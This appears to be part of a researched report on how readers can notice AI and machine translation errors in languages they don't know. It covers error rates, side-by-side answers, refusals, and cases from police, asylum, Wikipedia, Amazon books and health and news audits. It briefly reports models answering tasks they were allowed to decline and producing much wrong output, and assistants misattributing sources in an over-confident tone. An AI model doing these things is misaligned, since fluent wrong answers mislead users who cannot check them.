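Users would learn more from a model's error rate in each language than from a general notice. They still couldn't tell which answers were wrong, but the rate could help them decide when to check. Suppose that asking a pharmacist takes one unit of trouble and acting on a wrong answer causes eight. If a model is wrong 10 times in 100 in English, acting on its answers without checking causes 0.8 units of trouble on average, which is less than asking the pharmacist. If it is wrong 22 times in 100 in Yoruba, the average is 1.76 units, so checking is worthwhile.

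No published trial seems to have tested whether people would use such a figure this way. Mehandru and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle with probabilities and confidence estimates, and they turned their own quality scores into words because the raw numbers were hard to interpret.

Developers would also need an error rate that fits the tasks people ask for. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tested five recent models in up to 203 languages and found that their ranking changed with the task. GPT-5.4 was best at translation, while Claude Opus 4.6 was best at writing working code from instructions in many languages. Mukherjee and colleagues propose that companies publish a list of supported languages with each version of a model, along with quality and safety results for each language. They say no major provider publishes a full list. Anthropic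 partly does this by publishing exam scores for 14 languages, but it gives them as percentages of the English score, which most people couldn't turn into an error rate.

Developers cannot get a reliable list of the languages a model supports by asking it. Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model in 20 wordings, and Llama 4 Maverick's lists ranged from 1 to 183 languages. After the researchers checked whether it could write a sentence in each language it had named, only English was left on all 20 lists.

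### Showing a second answer in a stronger language

A chatbot could also show its English answer beside the answer in the user's language. This would help only people who can read both, but it could often show them that the two answers differ. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, counted the questions that a model got right in at least one of two languages. Even the best models tested got fewer than half of those questions right in both.

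Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in English and 40 in Bengali, including 30 that it answers correctly in both. It is then right in at least one language on 70 questions, and in both on 43% of those 70. One answer is right and the other wrong on 40 questions, so a reader who compares the two could see a conflict. Both answers are wrong on another 30, and if they are wrong in the same way, the comparison gives her no warning.

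*Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) found that the models' summaries mostly agreed across languages, but dates and quantities in the English answers often differed from those in other languages. A user might easily miss these differences in two long answers, so software would have to point them out.

Some evidence suggests that people act on contradictions they notice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Those inconsistencies were within one response, and no one seems to have tested the effect of conflicting answers in two languages. Two matching answers could do harm, since Navarrete's results suggest that a false claim becomes more convincing when it appears twice, even in different languages.

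### Refusing and referring

A refusal protects users from a bad answer whether or not they can judge it. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend that a model decline when it can't support a language reliably, and that it point the user to a language it handles better or a person who can help. The prompts in their tests explicitly allowed models to refuse, but on most tasks the models still attempted at least 94% of the requests, and much of what they produced was wrong.

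A refusal also withholds answers that would have been right. How much this harms users depends on what else they can do. A bilingual student can ask again in English, but someone who speaks only Dinka can't, and a referral helps her only if there is a clinic or helpline with Dinka speakers. In some cases, the model could refuse only part of a task. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of Mirandese, a small language of Portugal. A model that is good at Portuguese and Spanish may understand a question in Mirandese but be unable to write a decent reply, so it could offer to answer in Portuguese.

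They didn't test refusals or referrals on users. People might accept a referral, since Han and colleagues' participants with basic French bought professional translations even when doing so lost them points. But a user who wants a quick answer from a chatbot might keep rephrasing the question until it answers.

### Teaching people about machine translation

Some researchers want to teach people to use machine translation better. Carpuat and colleagues define machine translation literacy as knowing how the technology works, when it is useful and the consequences of using it for different purposes. They cite a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK. A third had used machine translation at work, and few had any formal training.

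Xiao and colleagues suggest that their museum task could become a training exercise, because it lets people experience the results of a bad translation with nothing at stake. Visitors who stayed to talk often asked why such systems make mistakes. But the researchers did not measure what visitors learned or whether they later used translation more carefully. Since clumsy English put visitors off about as much as misleading errors did, the exercise might also teach people to distrust bad prose, a habit that leaves them open to mistakes in fluent text.

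Practice alone may not be enough, since it didn't help participants with basic French spot the incorrect sentences in Han and colleagues' study. A course for hospital staff might help more if it taught them how to compare a backtranslation with the original, and when to stop and call an interpreter.

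## Cases from deployed systems

Researchers running a trial know in advance which translations are wrong, but in everyday use an error is noticed only if someone who can recognise it happens to read the text. Some errors last because the text reads well enough to satisfy the people who check it, and others because nobody who knows the language reads it. In the second case, even gibberish can stay online for years.

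### Police and asylum cases

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic greeting that means roughly "good morning". Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a report in the newspaper Haaretz quoted in *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement. The bulldozer added to their suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before, as Magid (2017) explains in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. The officers realised their mistake while questioning him and let him go.

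No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and Arabic speakers told Haaretz that anyone who knew the language could see the mismatch. The main failure was that nobody asked a colleague who could read Arabic. But the translation gave the officers no reason to ask, because it was grammatical and seemed to fit the picture. If the software had left the word in Arabic, as older systems often did with words they didn't know, the officers would have had to find someone to read it.

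Readers of Language Log suggested several causes. The software may have confused the word with a similar one meaning "slaughter them", or picked an obscure dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning". The greeting is colloquial, so it may have been rare in the training text. One reader noticed a link for rating the translation. An officer who didn't know Arabic could have rated it only by how the Hebrew read.

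An asylum case depended on an even smaller error. Deck's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* describes a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US court had rejected. She had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages, reviewed the case in 2020. According to the AI Incident Database, an automated tool had allegedly changed "I" to "we". The database lists the tool's developer as unknown.

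Both "we" and "I" are correct English, so the statement on its own gave no sign of a mistake. The judge noticed that the two accounts conflicted, but held this against the refugee rather than suspecting the translation. However, what is publicly known about the case comes largely from translators, who compete with the software.

Obvious failures can also do harm. The Taipei Times (2023) describes a case in which lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. They knew the app was failing, but apparently had no interpreter available.

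### Wikipedias with few speakers to check them

Verdict reported that between 2013 and 2020, an American teenager made over 100,000 edits to the Scots Wikipedia and created tens of thousands of pages, apparently in good faith. The teenager didn't know Scots and swapped English words for Scots ones, sometimes the wrong ones, while keeping the English grammar. One page described a village as "larger than a hamlet but smawer than a toun", according to Input's *Most of Scottish Wikipedia was written in garbled Scots*. A Reddit user called Ultach drew public attention to the problem in 2020.

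No AI was involved, and the pages weren't written in fluent Scots. They stayed up because most people who came across them couldn't tell that the Scots wasn't fluent, and the few people who could have told either didn't look at the pages or didn't manage to get them removed.

Machine translation lets people do the same thing faster, in languages they can't read at all. In September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions agreed to close the Greenlandic one. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had frequently produced nonsense, according to the committee member's comment in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. The only active administrator had academic expertise in Greenlandic and kept deleting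 such text, but couldn't keep up alone. Machine translation was only part of the reason for the closure. The committee also cited the lack of a community and an apparently negative attitude toward the project in Greenland.

Other small Wikipedia editions have similar problems. Volunteers working in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences had machine-translated portions. These figures don't show how much of the machine-translated text was wrong.

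Eurac Research's *Greenland* warns that Wikipedia's bad translations may also make new models translate worse. Developers may train on these translations because Wikipedia can be one of the largest bodies of online text in a language like Greenlandic. The warning is plausible because the models in Idahl and colleagues' experiments picked up the stiffness of the machine-translated text they were trained on. But nobody has yet traced a particular model's bad Greenlandic to Wikipedia, and developers who know about the problem can leave those pages out.

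### Sources that don't support the text

Wikipedia has also had trouble with AI translations between languages that many editors read well. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. One draft, about the La Bourdonnaye family of France, cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found that it didn't mention the family, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained whole paragraphs whose sources were about something else.

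Good prose is a much better explanation here than it is for Greenlandic. A false sentence with a footnote looks like a true one, so even a reader who knows the language perfectly has to open the source to find the problem. Lebleu also checked the first few translations on a list and found errors there, so the published examples weren't just the worst ones. But not all of OKA's work read well. Editors complained that many of its translators had very poor English and didn't read through their own text.

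Editors now block an OKA translator who gets four warnings in six months for adding text that its sources don't support and then adds more. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that translators must also have a second language model compare each draft with the original article. This suits the problem better than asking a model to find mistakes in general, because an added paragraph or a swapped source has no counterpart in the original. Zimmermann said early results were good, but gave no figures.

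### Books for learners of Cree and Ojibwe

Learners are the least likely to notice errors in a language. *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, one of a series of books on Amazon about Indigenous languages, was credited to Thomas Bear, supposedly a distinguished Cree expert. According to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, reporters could find no trace of him. They showed a sample to Kevin Lewis, a Cree teacher, who sensed within seconds that something was wrong. Most of the words were mistranslated or invented, and Lewis said Cree doesn't fully have adjectives.

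In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, the linguist Antti Arppe (2024) checked sample entries for verbs and nouns. Five of the first eight verbs were entirely wrong, and only one was largely right. Among the top seven nouns, the Cree word for "beaver" was translated as "time". The free version of ChatGPT produced similar lists when Arppe asked it for common Cree words, giving *mīcisow* as "to eat" among the verbs and as "good" among the adjectives. Yet it correctly explained another verb when Arppe asked about that verb alone, so a learner who tested it on one familiar word could easily have been reassured.

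Nobody has proved that a language model wrote the books. Three AI detectors rated the introduction of the adjectives book as entirely AI-generated, but these tools make mistakes, and Arppe inferred the method from the resemblance to ChatGPT's answers. Either way, the Cree wasn't fluent. The material around it, such as the English definitions and the author's biography, probably made the book look trustworthy to a beginner. Even the English was sometimes poor, as in an example sentence for "life" that repeated "if you embrace it" three times.

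Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic bought an Ojibwe book in the series and asked friends who knew the language whether they had seen it. Her son, who teaches Ojibwe, already had, according to Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*. She worried that learners would try to use what the books had taught them and end up hurt and discouraged. The books cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each. It is unclear from the reports how many people bought them or learned wrong words from them. Amazon removed the Cree adjectives book and several others after the reporters contacted the company, but a few similar books stayed on sale, and the Ojibwe series came back under new listings.

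### Which errors people report

Absurd errors are the most likely to become known. In September 2026, Facebook translated a Welsh news post about a sheep-shearing marathon as a story about two farmers who had completed an "ethnic harvesting challenge". A Bluesky user pointed out the error, and *Trust tech translation?* (Holderness, 2026) cited it as a warning against machine translation. The same sentence also contained a less obvious error, which the article doesn't mention. The farmers came from north Powys, part of a county, in the Welsh version, but from "the Powys village" in the English. Someone reading only the English would have no reason to question this.

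If clumsy or absurd errors are easier to notice, collections of cases will make fluent errors look rarer than they are. Suppose a service makes 1,000 clumsy errors and 1,000 fluent ones, and people report 50 of the clumsy ones but 5 of the fluent ones. Fluent errors would make up 9% of the reported cases, though they are half of all the errors. Serious harms are also more likely to be reported. A wrongful arrest makes the news, while a patient who takes a medicine at the wrong time may never trace the mistake to a leaflet.

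Cases also can't show how often such errors happen. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to Google figures cited by Colliander (2026) in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*. A few news stories a year would be consistent with one serious, unnoticed error per billion words, or 1,000 a month, but also with one per million words, or a million a month.

A translator in a group that helps refugees estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on, the Taipei Times reported. Such estimates have a similar weakness, because people may be more likely to ask a group like his for help after something has gone wrong. The share among all Afghan cases could be much lower, though it could also be higher among applicants who never find a translator.

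An institution could estimate how many errors it has missed by having two bilingual reviewers check the same documents independently. If one finds $n_1$ errors, the other finds $n_2$, and they have $m$ in common, an estimate of the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 30. Together they found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. However, the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If both reviewers tend to miss errors that read fluently, more than 5 remain.

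### Audits of answers about health and news

An audit avoids much of this bias because auditors check every answer in a set, whether or not anyone has complained. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked two chatbots more than 2,000 health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They rated 10% of GPT-3.5's English answers unacceptable, compared with 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and about 45% in Hindi, according to Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages*.

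GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the article appeared in 2024, so these rates are out of date. The model also graded its own answers, although people checked some of the grades. The researchers translated the questions from English and acknowledged that translation errors may have contributed to the bad answers. Answers counted as "unacceptable" if they were incomplete, contradictory or inappropriate, and a patient would find it hard to notice that an answer was incomplete.

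The other chatbot, MedAlpaca, did much worse, but its failures were easier to see. More than 67% of its answers in the three non-English languages were irrelevant or contradictory. When the researchers asked in Hindi about the outlook for chronic kidney disease, it began a general answer and then kept repeating the phrase "at the last stage". Sometimes it answered a Hindi or Chinese question in English, or gave no answer.

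A larger audit found similar problems in all 14 languages it covered. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluate more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*). They found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

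The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), stresses that assistants did this regardless of language. English speakers also got many bad answers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the main danger lies in languages a model handles poorly. But public broadcasters work in all 14 languages studied, so we can learn little from the audit about languages with hardly any news online. News answers also depend heavily on finding and citing recent articles, which a model can do badly even in its best language.

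Sourcing errors are hard for ordinary readers to notice because a wrong attribution reads as smoothly as a right one. The journalists could check the answers against the reporting, but a user who asks a chatbot to avoid reading several articles probably won't. In a companion guide, the EBU and BBC also list an over-confident tone among the assistants' failings. The journalists evaluated the answers in June and July 2025, and the EBU and BBC noted improvements since an earlier BBC study, so newer assistants may do better.
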